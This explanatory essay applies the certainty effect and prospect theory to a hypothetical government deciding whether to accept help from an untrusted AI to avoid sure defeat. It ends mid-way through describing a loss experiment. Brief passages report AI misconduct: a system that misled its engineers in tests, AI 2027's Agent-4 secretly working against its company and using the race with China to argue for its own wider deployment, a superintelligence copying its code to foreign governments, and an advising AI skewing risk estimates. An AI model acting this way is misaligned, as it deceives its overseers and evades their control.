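# The certainty effect when a faction weighs sure defeat against a possible AI catastrophe

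## The choice between sure defeat and a possible AI catastrophe

The certainty effect is the tendency to give a certain outcome more weight, relative to a probable one, than expected utility theory allows. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named it in *Prospect Theory*, their 1979 paper on how people choose between risky options, and experiments on it have mostly involved sums of money. It may also matter in a choice with far higher stakes, where a group believes it will certainly lose to a human enemy unless it accepts help from an AI system it does not trust. The danger from the AI is only a probability. No experiment seems to have tested this exact choice, so we can only infer what people would do from other settings.

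Suppose a government is losing a war. Its advisers agree that the capital will fall within months unless the army hands its planning, air defence and cyber operations to a new AI system. The engineers who built the system doubt its loyalty because it has misled them in tests and they cannot tell why. When pressed, they estimate a probability p that it will cause a catastrophe worse than losing the war. The cabinet can refuse the system's help or accept it.

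The faction making this choice need not be a government. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) look at civil wars, proxy wars and armed groups, and suggest that time pressure and scarcity could push the parties to such wars into deploying misaligned AI (systems whose goals differ from those their makers intended). They call this the most speculative of the three dangers they examine. The danger depends on such groups obtaining highly capable AI, and commanders may prefer a weapon they can predict.

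The offer could even come from the AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite Lukas Gloor's suggestion that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, might send copies of its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. They also quote a strategy paper in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang describe a choice similar to the cabinet's. Recalling the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", the three warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative is to fall behind a rival. They summarize the choice as "risk omnicide or lose", where omnicide means the killing of everyone.

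### Two gambles and a threshold

Expected utility theory is the usual standard for choices under risk. The decider gives each possible outcome a number for how good or bad it would be (its utility), multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the products for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats this as an account of how people should choose, and notes that classical economists often used it to describe how people do choose. The certainty effect is evidence against the theory as a description of behaviour, but whether people who show the effect are choosing badly is a separate question.

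The cabinet's outcomes are easiest to compare as losses. Victory without a catastrophe is the best available outcome, so its loss is zero. D is the loss from defeat, and C is the larger loss from an AI catastrophe.

| Option | Outcome | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the AI's help | Defeat | 1 | D |
| Accept the AI's help | AI catastrophe | p | C |
| Accept the AI's help | Victory, no catastrophe | 1 − p | 0 |

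Refusing therefore brings a sure loss, meaning a loss that follows with probability 1, and its expected loss is simply D. The expected loss from accepting is p × C + (1 − p) × 0, or pC. The faction does better by accepting when pC is smaller than D, and dividing both sides by C gives the rule:

accept if p < D/C

The loss ratio, D/C, is how bad defeat is compared with an AI catastrophe. Under expected utility theory, it is also the acceptance threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe, p, that the faction would accept to avoid sure defeat. When p equals D/C, the two options are equally bad.

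Now let D = 1 and C = 2, so that the catastrophe is twice as bad as defeat. The acceptance threshold is then 50%. If the engineers put the probability of catastrophe at 40%, accepting has an expected loss of 0.8 against 1 for refusing, so the cabinet should accept. At 60%, the expected loss from accepting is 1.2, so it should refuse. These numbers are for convenience, and many people would call C = 2 far too low, especially if the catastrophe kills everyone on both sides. If D stays at 1, the threshold falls to 10% when C = 10 and to 1% when C = 100. The loss ratio matters as much as the probability, though advisers are much more likely to brief a cabinet on the probability.

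Writers who model AI races have also had to choose a loss ratio, usually under another name. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled teams that skimp on safety to finish first, and found that more enmity between the teams can raise the risk of disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains enmity in a later version of the model, where a value of 0.4 means that a firm regards a rival's win as 40% as bad as disaster. This is a loss ratio of 0.4, so a firm with those values would accept up to a 40% risk of disaster if it faced the cabinet's two options.

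Other models use different ratios. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats decisive defeat by a rival state and an AI catastrophe as equally bad, which would make the threshold 100%, but notes that this is probably unrealistic because states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow the cost of losing control to exceed the whole benefit of a safe victory, because extinction could outweigh any strategic gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes actors who see the cost of coming second as infinite and strip away safety measures to move faster. For them, and for anyone who takes "Better dead than Red" literally, D exceeds C, and no value of p would make them refuse the gamble.

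Within expected utility theory, saying that C is twice D means that the faction would be indifferent between sure defeat and a 50% chance of catastrophe. But asking ministers for that point of indifference would be a poor way to measure C, because one of the options is certain and the certainty effect would distort their answers. A better question compares two risks, such as a 50% chance of defeat and a 25% chance of catastrophe. If C is twice D, those two should also seem equally bad.

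### Where the counting starts, and what certainty adds

The table measures every outcome as a loss relative to victory, but people may use a different reference point, the state of affairs from which they count gains and losses. Often it is the status quo. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) give the example of a $20 bet on a coin toss. The standard treatment describes the bet as an even chance of ending up with $20 more or $20 less in total wealth, whereas people normally think of it as winning or losing $20.

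Moving the reference point doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. Suppose the ministers already consider the war lost and count from defeat. Refusing then gives them 0. Accepting gives a gain of 1 if they win and a loss of 1 if catastrophe follows, since C is worse than D by 1. The expected value of accepting is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p, which is positive when p is below 50%, as before. But the two versions may feel different to the ministers, because they have something to gain when they count from defeat and can only lose when they count from victory.

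Framing means describing the same outcomes and probabilities in different words or groupings. In the best-known example, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), most respondents preferred saving 200 lives for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600. When a second group read the same problem with the outcomes worded as deaths, most preferred the gamble. Tversky and Kahneman took rational choice to require that preferences not reverse when only the wording changes. An adviser who reports an "85% chance of victory" and one who reports a "15% chance of catastrophe" have given the cabinet the same information.

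The certainty effect also distorts how the faction weighs probabilities. Next to a sure defeat, a probable catastrophe can carry less weight than its expected loss, pC, so the faction may accept the AI's help even when p is above 50%. Kahneman and Tversky linked the effect to risk seeking when one option is a sure loss, but the evidence for that link needs checking before anyone applies it to a war. That evidence runs from the Allais paradox, a pair of choices that expected utility theory cannot fit, to prospect theory, which they proposed as a replacement.

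### What the rule takes for granted

The rule "accept if p < D/C" holds only if:

- defeat really is certain without the AI (writing q for the probability of defeat if the faction refuses, q = 1);
- the AI's help brings victory unless catastrophe follows;
- the faction knows p;
- there is no third option.

The most detailed published story of such a choice meets none of these conditions. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario about the next stages of AI development that is meant to be plausible, an American company called OpenBrain finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is secretly working against it. Worried researchers tell an oversight committee of executives and officials that there is a serious chance of AI takeover if the company goes on trusting Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the Chinese competitor, is just two months behind. OpenBrain is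 in danger of losing its lead, but nobody in the debate can be certain that it will, and nobody offers a value for p.

The assumption that there are only two options looks the most likely to fail in real cases. Even the story has at least four others: an emergency treaty, sabotage of the Chinese project, extra safety training and monitoring for Agent-4, and a return to the weaker Agent-3. The less worried side calls the treaty and the sabotage extreme and unlikely. In practice, too, people probably dismiss a third option as unworkable before anyone has estimated its expected loss. Yet even a mediocre option can have the lowest expected loss. If D = 1, C = 2 and p = 40%, accepting has an expected loss of 0.8 and refusing has a loss of 1. An older and better understood system that left a 60% chance of defeat and a 5% chance of catastrophe would have an expected loss of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, which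 is lower than either.

The assumption that the cabinet knows p, the probability of catastrophe, is nearly as implausible. Roussel and colleagues use 15% as the risk when states race to superintelligence, but the survey results in their footnote vary widely. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale, and in an earlier survey the estimate for bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%. How much this spread matters depends on the loss ratio, C. With C = 2, the cabinet accepts the gamble whether it takes p to be 5%, 15% or 31%, since all three are below the 50% threshold. With C = 10, the threshold is 10%, so the cabinet accepts at 5% but refuses at 15% or 31%. The surveys also concern humanity's whole transition to advanced AI, while the cabinet needs the odds for one system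 in one war.

If the ministers can say how much they trust each estimate, they can weight the estimates accordingly and use the average as p. If they cannot, expected utility theory has a real difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on rivals to the theory (2022) counts imprecise probabilities among the four major challenges to it. An AI that advises a losing army could also shape the estimates of its own danger and of the enemy's strength. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the untrustworthy AI uses the competition with China to argue for its own wider deployment. Rendall and colleagues point to past cases in which human groups with privileged information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats, which is one reason to doubt forecasts of certain defeat.

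The AI might also stay loyal but fail to win the war. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat an AI-assisted attack on nuclear forces even if the attacker had superintelligence. They also report other analysts' view that espionage would soon erase any lead. If, in the running example, the AI's help brings victory only half the time when no catastrophe occurs, the expected loss from accepting it is 2p + 0.5(1 − p). This is below 1 only when p is under about 33%, down from the earlier threshold of 50%.

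The first row of the table also assumes that refusal leads to defeat and nothing worse, but the enemy may be using dangerous AI of its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* makes the point that, in a race, waiting does not protect the second mover from the first mover's mistakes. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy describes a model in which firms may keep racing even after the expected value of success has turned negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part. If refusing the AI's help still leaves a 20% chance of catastrophe from the enemy's AI, and defeat otherwise, the expected loss from refusing rises from 1 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the acceptance threshold rises to 60%. A faction in that position could accept a risk above 50% without any certainty effect, so an observer who knew only that it had accepted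 a 55% risk could not tell whether it had overweighted certain defeat or had taken the enemy's AI into account.

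## How certainty gains extra weight: the Allais paradox and prospect theory

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known counterexample to expected utility theory in 1952, before the term "certainty effect" existed, and published it in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* (1953). The counterexample consists of two choices with prizes in French francs. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) sets out the choices and their history.

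In the first choice, you can take 100 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can take an 11% chance of 100 million or a 10% chance of 500 million, and you get nothing if the gamble you chose fails.

Many people take the sure 100 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of 500 million in the second. If 100 million is guaranteed, even a 1% risk of ending up with nothing seems foolish. When the odds are poor either way, 10% and 11% feel much the same, so people choose the bigger prize. Allais put the problem to about a hundred people later in 1952, and 46% gave answers that conflict with expected utility theory.

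### Why the two answers conflict

Write u(100) for the utility of 100 million francs and u(500) for the utility of 500 million. The theory lets us choose the zero point of the scale, so let u(0) = 0. Someone who prefers the sure 100 million must have

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100)

Subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides leaves

0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500)

But someone who prefers a 10% chance of 500 million to an 11% chance of 100 million must have

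0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100)

These two lines contradict each other. Assuming the person is very cautious about money doesn't resolve the contradiction, because caution only changes the values of u(100) and u(500), and no values satisfy both lines.

A lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which will be drawn, may make it easier to see what has gone wrong. The prizes are in millions of francs.

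| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: sure 100 million | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First choice: gamble | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Second choice: 11% chance of 100 million | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Second choice: 10% chance of 500 million | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Tickets 12–100 pay 100 million under either option in the first choice and nothing under either option in the second, so they give no reason to prefer one option to the other. For tickets 1–11, each option pays the same in both choices, yet people switch from one option to the other. Economists call this the common-consequence effect, a change of preference when one outcome shared by both options is replaced by another.

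The switch breaks the independence axiom. Suppose you like lottery P at least as much as lottery Q, and each is mixed, in the same proportions, with a third lottery R. According to the axiom, you should like the mixture containing P at least as much as the mixture containing Q, whatever R is. In Allais's problem, P is 100 million for certain and Q is a lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Each option gives an 11% chance of playing P or Q and an 89% chance of R, where R is 100 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Both choices should therefore depend only on whether you prefer P to Q, and not on R.

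This argument has a second premise, which Mongin calls the principle of compound lotteries. It treats an 11% chance of playing a lottery with a 10/11 chance of paying 500 million as equivalent to a 10% chance of 500 million. The experiments don't show whether people are violating the independence axiom or this principle. Most decision theorists blame the axiom, partly because that makes it easier to build alternative theories.

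Allais also had another counterexample, now known as the common-ratio effect, in which people's preference changes when the probabilities in both options are multiplied by the same fraction. Andreoni and Sprenger (2009), in *Certain and Uncertain Utility*, give a simple version. (Allais's original example was more complicated, according to Mongin.) You choose between 100 million for certain and a 98% chance of 500 million, and then between a 1% chance of 100 million and a 0.98% chance of 500 million. People commonly choose the sure 100 million in the first case and the 0.98% chance of 500 million in the second.

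Preferring the sure 100 million means u(100) > 0.98 × u(500). Dividing both sides by 100 gives 0.01 × u(100) > 0.0098 × u(500), so the same person should also prefer a 1% chance of 100 million to a 0.98% chance of 500 million. The independence axiom gives the same result, since the second pair of options is the first pair mixed with a 99% chance of nothing.

In both problems people favour the safer option when it is completely safe and abandon it when it is only a little safer. Kahneman and Tversky used this tendency, the certainty effect, to explain the paradox. Mongin complains, fairly, that the common-consequence effect has a precise definition while the certainty effect has mostly remained an intuition. Prospect theory makes the intuition more exact, but the experiments behind it come first.

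### The same choices with gains and losses

For *Prospect Theory*, Kahneman and Tversky gave students and university staff in Israel booklets of hypothetical choices. The amounts were in Israeli pounds, and the median monthly family income after tax was about 3,000 pounds, so respondents who took the questions seriously were imagining substantial gains or losses.

Kahneman and Tversky tested a version of Allais's first problem with smaller prizes and found the expected pattern. Of 72 respondents, 82% preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. When the shared 66% chance of 2,400 was removed from both options, 83% chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400. In all, 61% made both choices. The effect also appeared with holidays as prizes. A guaranteed week in England was preferred by 78% to a 50% chance of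 three weeks in England, France and Italy, but 67% preferred a 5% chance of the longer tour to a 10% chance of the shorter one.

Then they turned the gains into losses. The table gives the share of respondents who chose the larger amount at the lower probability.

| Smaller amount | Larger amount | Chose the larger amount: gains | Chose the larger amount: losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 80% chance of 4,000 | 20% | 92% |
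| 25% chance of 3,000 | 20% chance of 4,000 | 65% | 42% |
| 90% chance of 3,000 | 45% chance of 6,000 | 14% | 92% |
| 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 0.1% chance of 6,000 | 73% | 30% |

The 92% in the top row matters most for the cabinet. That share of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. The gamble has an expected loss of 3,200, so they accepted a worse average result for a one-in-five chance of losing nothing. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the sure 3,000 even though the gamble had a higher expected value. Kahneman and Tversky called this reversal of risk preferences between gains and losses the reflection effect.

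The reflection effect and the certainty effect are easy to confuse because both appear in the top row. In the third row, neither option is certain and both have an expected loss of 2,700, yet 92% still chose the larger, less likely loss. People can therefore gamble on losses even when no option is certain, so a cabinet's gamble to avoid defeat is not enough on its own to show the certainty effect.

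The evidence for the certainty effect is the change between the first two rows. The second row has the same losses as the first, but each probability is a quarter as large. Under expected utility theory, anyone who prefers an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000 must also prefer a 20% chance of losing 4,000 to a 25% chance of losing 3,000. Yet the share who chose the larger loss fell from 92% to 42%. If the same 95 people answered both questions, at least half switched. Only a slim majority of 58% chose the smaller loss in the second row, and Kahneman and Tversky did not mark that result as statistically significant, so the size of the fall is better evidence than the majority.

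These are also answers to hypothetical questions about money, and researchers still dispute how reliably the loss results hold up.

### Why certainty makes a loss worse

A liking for certainty explains the Allais answers well enough, but it doesn't explain choices about losses. A sure gain has no variance and no chance of disappointment, so people who like certainty will accept a smaller expected gain to get it. They would also take the sure loss of 3,000, which has no variance and a smaller expected loss than the gamble, but only 8% of people chose it.

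*Prospect Theory* offers a different explanation, in which certainty makes an outcome count for more, whether it is good or bad. Suppose a sure outcome gets a weight of 1, while an outcome with an 80% chance gets a weight of about 0.67. The gamble's 4,000 then counts for less than its probability justifies. This makes the gamble less attractive when the 4,000 is a gain, so people take the sure thing, and less frightening when it is a loss, so they gamble.

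The effect shrinks when both losses are uncertain. Cutting the chance of losing 3,000 from 100% to 25% greatly reduces the weight people give that loss, because it is no longer certain. Cutting the chance of losing 4,000 from 80% to 20% reduces the weight much less, because that loss was never certain. The smaller loss, which was intolerable when it was sure, then starts to look like the better option.

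Prospect theory turns this into arithmetic by changing two parts of expected utility theory. A value function, v, measures how good or bad an outcome seems relative to the reference point. A probability weighting function, w(p), replaces each stated probability with the weight it carries in the choice. A gamble with a single possible loss x at probability p, and otherwise no change, then has the value

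w(p) × v(−x)

The weight people give an outcome when choosing can differ from how likely they believe it is. Someone can know that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads and still give heads a weight below 0.5.

Weights of this sort make room for the Allais answers. Apply them to the original problem. Someone who takes the sure 100 million must have

v(100) > w(0.89) × v(100) + w(0.10) × v(500)

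and someone who takes the 10% chance of 500 million must have

w(0.10) × v(500) > w(0.11) × v(100)

Combining the two gives 1 − w(0.89) > w(0.11), or w(0.89) + w(0.11) < 1. The two probabilities add up to 100%, but their weights add up to less than the weight of a certainty. Kahneman and Tversky called this property subcertainty. It is a fairly exact statement of the certainty effect, because a sure outcome loses some of its weight when it is split into two uncertain parts.

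### The 1992 formulas

Because the 1979 theory weighted each probability separately, it could predict that people would choose an option that was plainly worse than another. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people spot and discard such options before weighing the others. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fixed this by weighting cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of losing at least a given amount. Their new version, cumulative prospect theory, also handles gambles with any number of outcomes and allows different weights for gains and losses. For a gamble with probability p of losing x and otherwise no change, the formula is still w(p) × v(−x), so the fix doesn't affect a choice as simple as the cabinet's.

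To estimate the two functions, they recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer displayed a gamble, such as a 50% chance of losing $100, beside a series of sure amounts, and the students chose between the gamble and each amount. These choices revealed the sure loss that each student found as bad as the gamble. Each student received $25 regardless of their choices.

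The value function they fitted is

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for losses

where 0.88 and 2.25 are the medians across the students. An exponent below 1 bends the curve, so that each extra dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Doubling a loss makes it seem 1.84 times as bad. The figure of 2.25 measures loss aversion, the extra force of a loss compared with a gain of the same size. It drops out whenever every outcome is a loss or no change, because it multiplies both sides of the comparison. If the ministers count from victory, loss aversion can't push them towards the AI or away from it.

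For the weighting function, they used

w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d)

with a median d of 0.69 for losses and 0.61 for gains. If d were 1, w(p) would equal p and the weights would match the probabilities. The further d falls below 1, the more the weights are distorted, so the distortion is slightly greater for gains. For a 50% chance of a loss, p^d and (1 − p)^d are both about 0.620. They add up to 1.240, which becomes 1.365 when raised to the power 1/0.69, and 0.620 divided by 1.365 is 0.454.

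| Stated probability of the loss | Weight, w(p) | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 0.111 | 2.2 |
| 50% | 0.454 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 0.775 | 0.86 |
| 95% | 0.850 | 0.89 |
| 99% | 0.945 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

At the bottom of the table, the step from 99% to 100% adds 0.055 to the weight. Between 50% and 90%, each percentage point adds about 0.008. The last percentage point before certainty therefore adds nearly seven times as much weight as a typical point in that range.

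The students' answers show a similar effect without any formula. A typical student found a 99% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $190. Raising the chance from 99% to 100% was therefore as bad as adding $10 to a sure loss, though it raised the expected loss by only $2. The curve of the value function explains little of this difference. If the students had not distorted the probabilities, the curve would have made the 99% chance as bad as a sure loss of about $198.

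The weighting at the top of the table has the opposite effect. A 1% chance of a loss gets four times its proper weight, which makes people cautious. In *Prospect Theory*, 83% of respondents preferred a sure loss of 5 to a 0.1% chance of losing 5,000, although the expected loss is the same. People make the same kind of choice when they buy insurance. Tversky and Kahneman found both tendencies in the same students. When the probability of loss was 50% or more, 87% of choices favoured the gamble over a sure loss equal to its expected value, but when it was 10% or less, only 20% did. The pattern reversed for gains, and 22 of the 25 students showed all four tendencies. Whether people gamble to avoid a sure loss therefore depends heavily on the probability of the larger loss, which for the cabinet is p.

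The formula is least reliable at the extremes. Tversky and Kahneman thought it fitted well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the entries for 1% and 99% are extrapolations. They warned that people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. A faction could do either with a stated 1% probability of AI catastrophe.

The shape of the curve near certainty is also somewhat uncertain. Allais wrote of a "preference for security in the neighbourhood of certainty", and thought that people far from certainty behave much as expected utility theory requires. Andreoni and Sprenger build on this idea with a model that has a sudden jump, using one utility scale for certain outcomes and another for everything else. Their model concerns gains. If losses work the same way, a single percentage point of doubt would remove all the extra weight that certainty gives to defeat, whereas the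 1992 curve removes it gradually.

### Two reasons to gamble on a loss

Prospect theory gives two separate reasons why someone might gamble to avoid a sure loss. The first is that the value function flattens as losses grow. If losing 4,000 seems less than a third worse than losing 3,000, risking the larger loss for a chance of losing nothing becomes more tempting. Only the second reason is the certainty effect, in which people give a sure loss full weight but a probable loss less weight than its probability warrants.

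We can use the 1992 medians to apply each reason separately to the choice in which 92% of respondents gambled. In this table, a loss of 4,000 counts as 1, and higher numbers are worse.

| What the calculation includes | Sure loss of 3,000 | 80% chance of losing 4,000 | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reason | 0.750 | 0.800 | Sure loss |
| Bend in the value function only | 0.776 | 0.800 | Sure loss |
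| Probability weighting only | 0.750 | 0.669 | Gamble |
| Both | 0.776 | 0.669 | Gamble |

With these parameters, the bend is too slight to make anyone gamble, but the weighting of probabilities is enough on its own. If the exponent were below about 0.78 instead of 0.88, however, the bend could produce the gamble without any certainty effect. So we can't tell from a single choice between a sure loss and a gamble whether the bend or the weighting is responsible.

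A second choice with smaller probabilities can, in principle, separate the effect of probability weights from that of a bent value function. A bent value function alone would lead people to prefer an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000, and also a 20% chance of losing 4,000 to a 25% chance of losing 3,000, because cutting both probabilities to a quarter leaves the comparison of values unchanged. With the 1992 weights, the preference reverses. The 20% chance of losing 4,000 scores 0.257 and the 25% chance of losing 3,000 scores 0.228, where a higher score is worse. This matches the 58% who chose the smaller loss.

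There is separate evidence for the bend. Kahneman and Tversky offered 64 people a choice between a 25% chance of losing 6,000 and a gamble with a 25% chance of losing 4,000 and another 25% chance of losing 2,000. In the 1979 theory all three losses have the same weight, so only the value function can explain a preference, and 70% chose the single large loss. (The inference is less clean in the 1992 version, which gives the 4,000 and the 2,000 different weights.)

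They also showed that whether people see an outcome as a gain or a loss depends on their reference point. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 and then choose between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining another 1,000, and 84% took the sure gain. A different group imagined receiving 2,000 and chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000, and 69% gambled. Both groups faced the same final sums, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

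Tversky and Kahneman give an example in which both reasons contribute. On their estimates, a sure loss of $100 is as bad as a 64% chance of losing $200. Without the bend or the weighting, the figure would be 50%. The bend alone would raise it to about 54% and the weighting alone to about 57%, so the certainty effect contributes more than the bend but explains only part of the willingness to gamble.

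The medians shouldn't be trusted too far, since they come from 25 students considering losses of no more than $400. They also don't fit all of the 1979 results. For the choice between a 90% chance of losing 3,000 and a 45% chance of losing 6,000, they predict a near tie, with scores of 0.421 and 0.423 if a loss of 6,000 counts as 1, but 92% of respondents chose the 45% chance.

The cabinet's loss ratio may already include the bend in the value function. D and C are meant to measure how bad defeat and catastrophe seem to the ministers, not deaths or lost territory. If a catastrophe with ten times the deaths seems only twice as bad to them as defeat, then C is twice D, and applying the exponent of 0.88 would count their diminishing sensitivity to losses twice. If so, only the weighting of probabilities can move their choice away from the rule p < D/C.

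The weighting function makes C harder to measure, even when neither outcome is certain. Suppose the ministers found a 50% chance of defeat and a 25% chance of catastrophe equally bad. Those probabilities have weights of 0.454 and 0.294, so the ministers would be treating catastrophe as about 1.5 times as bad as defeat, rather than twice as bad, as the unweighted probabilities would imply.

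## How well the effect holds up, and whether it holds for losses

Kahneman and Tversky asked between 64 and 141 people each of their 1979 questions. In the summer of 2019, an international team gave 17 of the same choices to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The team left out the two holiday questions and one about insurance, and scaled the amounts to local incomes, so 2,000 Israeli pounds became $4,000 in the United States. The payoffs were hypothetical in both studies.

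The original pattern mostly reappeared. Sixteen of the 17 choices had produced a clear majority in 1979, and 15 of those 16 produced the same majority again when the team pooled the countries. But when each choice in each country is counted separately, 77% of the effects were smaller than the originals. For example, 65% of people preferred a 20% chance of winning 4,000 to a 25% chance of winning 3,000 in 1979, but only 51% did in 2019, about an even split.

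The three questions that included a sure loss had the same results as before. Most people gambled to avoid sure losses of 3,000 and 500 but accepted a sure loss of 5.

The better evidence for the certainty effect comes from comparing the question about a sure loss of 3,000 with a scaled-down version in which both probabilities are a quarter as large. As in 1979, fewer people chose the larger loss in the scaled-down version, and this shift appeared in all 19 countries. It is the most direct support for applying the certainty effect to losses. But the shift was from a majority to a nearly even split, with 51% still choosing the larger loss in the scaled-down version. In 1979 only 42% did, so a slim majority chose the smaller loss.

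The reflection effect held up less well. Every comparison that failed in some countries tested this effect, and one of them, which compared a tiny chance of a large gain with a tiny chance of a large loss, succeeded in only 63% of countries. People's attitudes to gains are therefore an unreliable guide to their attitudes to losses. This is a problem because most research on the certainty effect has used gains.

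### Is the switch a preference or just noise?

In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) collected 143 versions of the common-ratio problem from 39 articles, with 14,909 pairs of answers in total. For each version, they compared how many people switched in the expected direction, from the sure prize to the riskier gamble, with how many switched the other way. The effect appeared in 59% of the versions, 30% showed no clear effect, and 11% showed the reverse.

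How often the effect appears depends a lot on how the experimenter sets up the problem. In one experiment from the collection, 24 of 137 people made the expected switch when the experimenters cut the probabilities to three-quarters of their original size, and 87 did when they cut them to a twentieth. When the experimenters presented that last pair of choices as frequencies, the number who switched fell to 41. Blavatskyy and colleagues also found more switching when the sure prize was close in size to the larger one.

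People don't always choose the same option when they face the same choice twice. This randomness could produce the effect in someone who otherwise follows expected utility theory, as McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*.

Suppose a sure $30 is worth 30 points to you and an 80% chance of $40 is worth 28. You prefer the sure $30, but random error sometimes leads you to pick the gamble, so you take the sure money 90% of the time. If both probabilities fall to a quarter of their original values, the options are worth 7.5 and 7 points, and the gap between them is a quarter as wide. If the errors stay the same size and follow a bell curve, you will take the safer option only about 63% of the time. The usual test would count this fall from 90% to 63% as a common-ratio effect, even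 though your preferences never changed.

McGranaghan and her co-authors therefore asked people for valuations. In such a test, you might name the sure sum you'd value as much as an 80% chance of $40, and then the sum for which a 25% chance would be as good as a 20% chance of $40. Under expected utility theory, the two sums should be equal. If certainty has a special appeal, the sure sum should be smaller, perhaps $28 compared with $31. Random errors might raise or lower individual answers, but under common assumptions they shouldn't favour one direction. In an online experiment with 900 participants, the researchers found no systematic preference for certainty.

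Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, replied that valuations have a bias of their own. In an example using their model, a person's utility is the square root of the money, so an 80% chance of about $39 has a utility of 5, the same as a sure $25. If random error turns the 5 into 4 or 6, the stated value will be $16 or $36, averaging $26. When the probabilities are a quarter as large, an error of the same size has four times the effect. The 5 becomes 1 or 9, and the stated value will be $1 or $81, averaging $41. The averages differ by $15 even though this person follows expected utility theory apart from the errors. McGranaghan and her co-authors acknowledge that averages can mislead in this way. They also used a test based only on which valuation is higher, but Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this test can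 also fail if the errors in the two valuations are related in certain ways.

They recommend a stricter test of choices, which requires the majority to change sides. A fall from 67% to 33% would count, but the fall from 90% to 63% in the example above would not, because you still choose the safer option more than half the time. By this standard, 41% of the 143 earlier versions show the effect and 7% show its reverse. In the 2024 experiments, both figures are 10%.

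Some of the gap between 41% and 10% probably comes from the choice of sums. Echenique and Tserenjigmid worked out how a hypothetical person who follows prospect theory would choose across 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. The person switched in 383 of them, or 10.5%, and in all of those the sure prize was within about 20% of the gamble's expected value. Earlier experimenters had mostly used sums in that range, while the 2024 study used a wider range. This could explain why the effect was rare in 2024, but not why the reverse was just as common, since the hypothetical person never made the reverse switch.

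Noise can also produce a false positive on the stricter test, at least when the test is applied to a group. Suppose 60% of people have the mild preference for the sure $30 described above, and the other 40% strongly prefer the gamble. With the same random errors, about 54% of the group would take the sure $30, but only about 40% would take the safer option after the probabilities were cut. The majority choice would switch even though nobody had a common-ratio preference.

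Researchers still disagree about how well the effect holds up. An undated research summary from Caltech reports small but significant common-ratio preferences and a systematic *reverse* of Allais's common-consequence effect. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), the latest paper from the valuation side, covers a wide range of prizes and probabilities and finds patterns that no leading theory explains, presumably including prospect theory.

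I think people do switch in the classic problems, but the switch is weaker evidence of a general preference for certainty than it seemed in 1979.

The evidence is even weaker for losses. The 19-country result doesn't clearly pass the stricter test, because the majority for gambling shrank to a tie instead of becoming a minority.

### A test with losses

Weber (2007), in *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, tested the common-consequence effect with losses on 229 undergraduates at Rutgers University. Students compared a sure loss of $250 with a gamble that had an 89% chance of losing $250, a 10% chance of losing more and a 1% chance of losing nothing. A computer adjusted the larger loss until the student found the two options equally bad. In a companion question, Weber replaced the shared 89% chance of losing $250 with an 89% chance of losing nothing, so neither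 option was certain.

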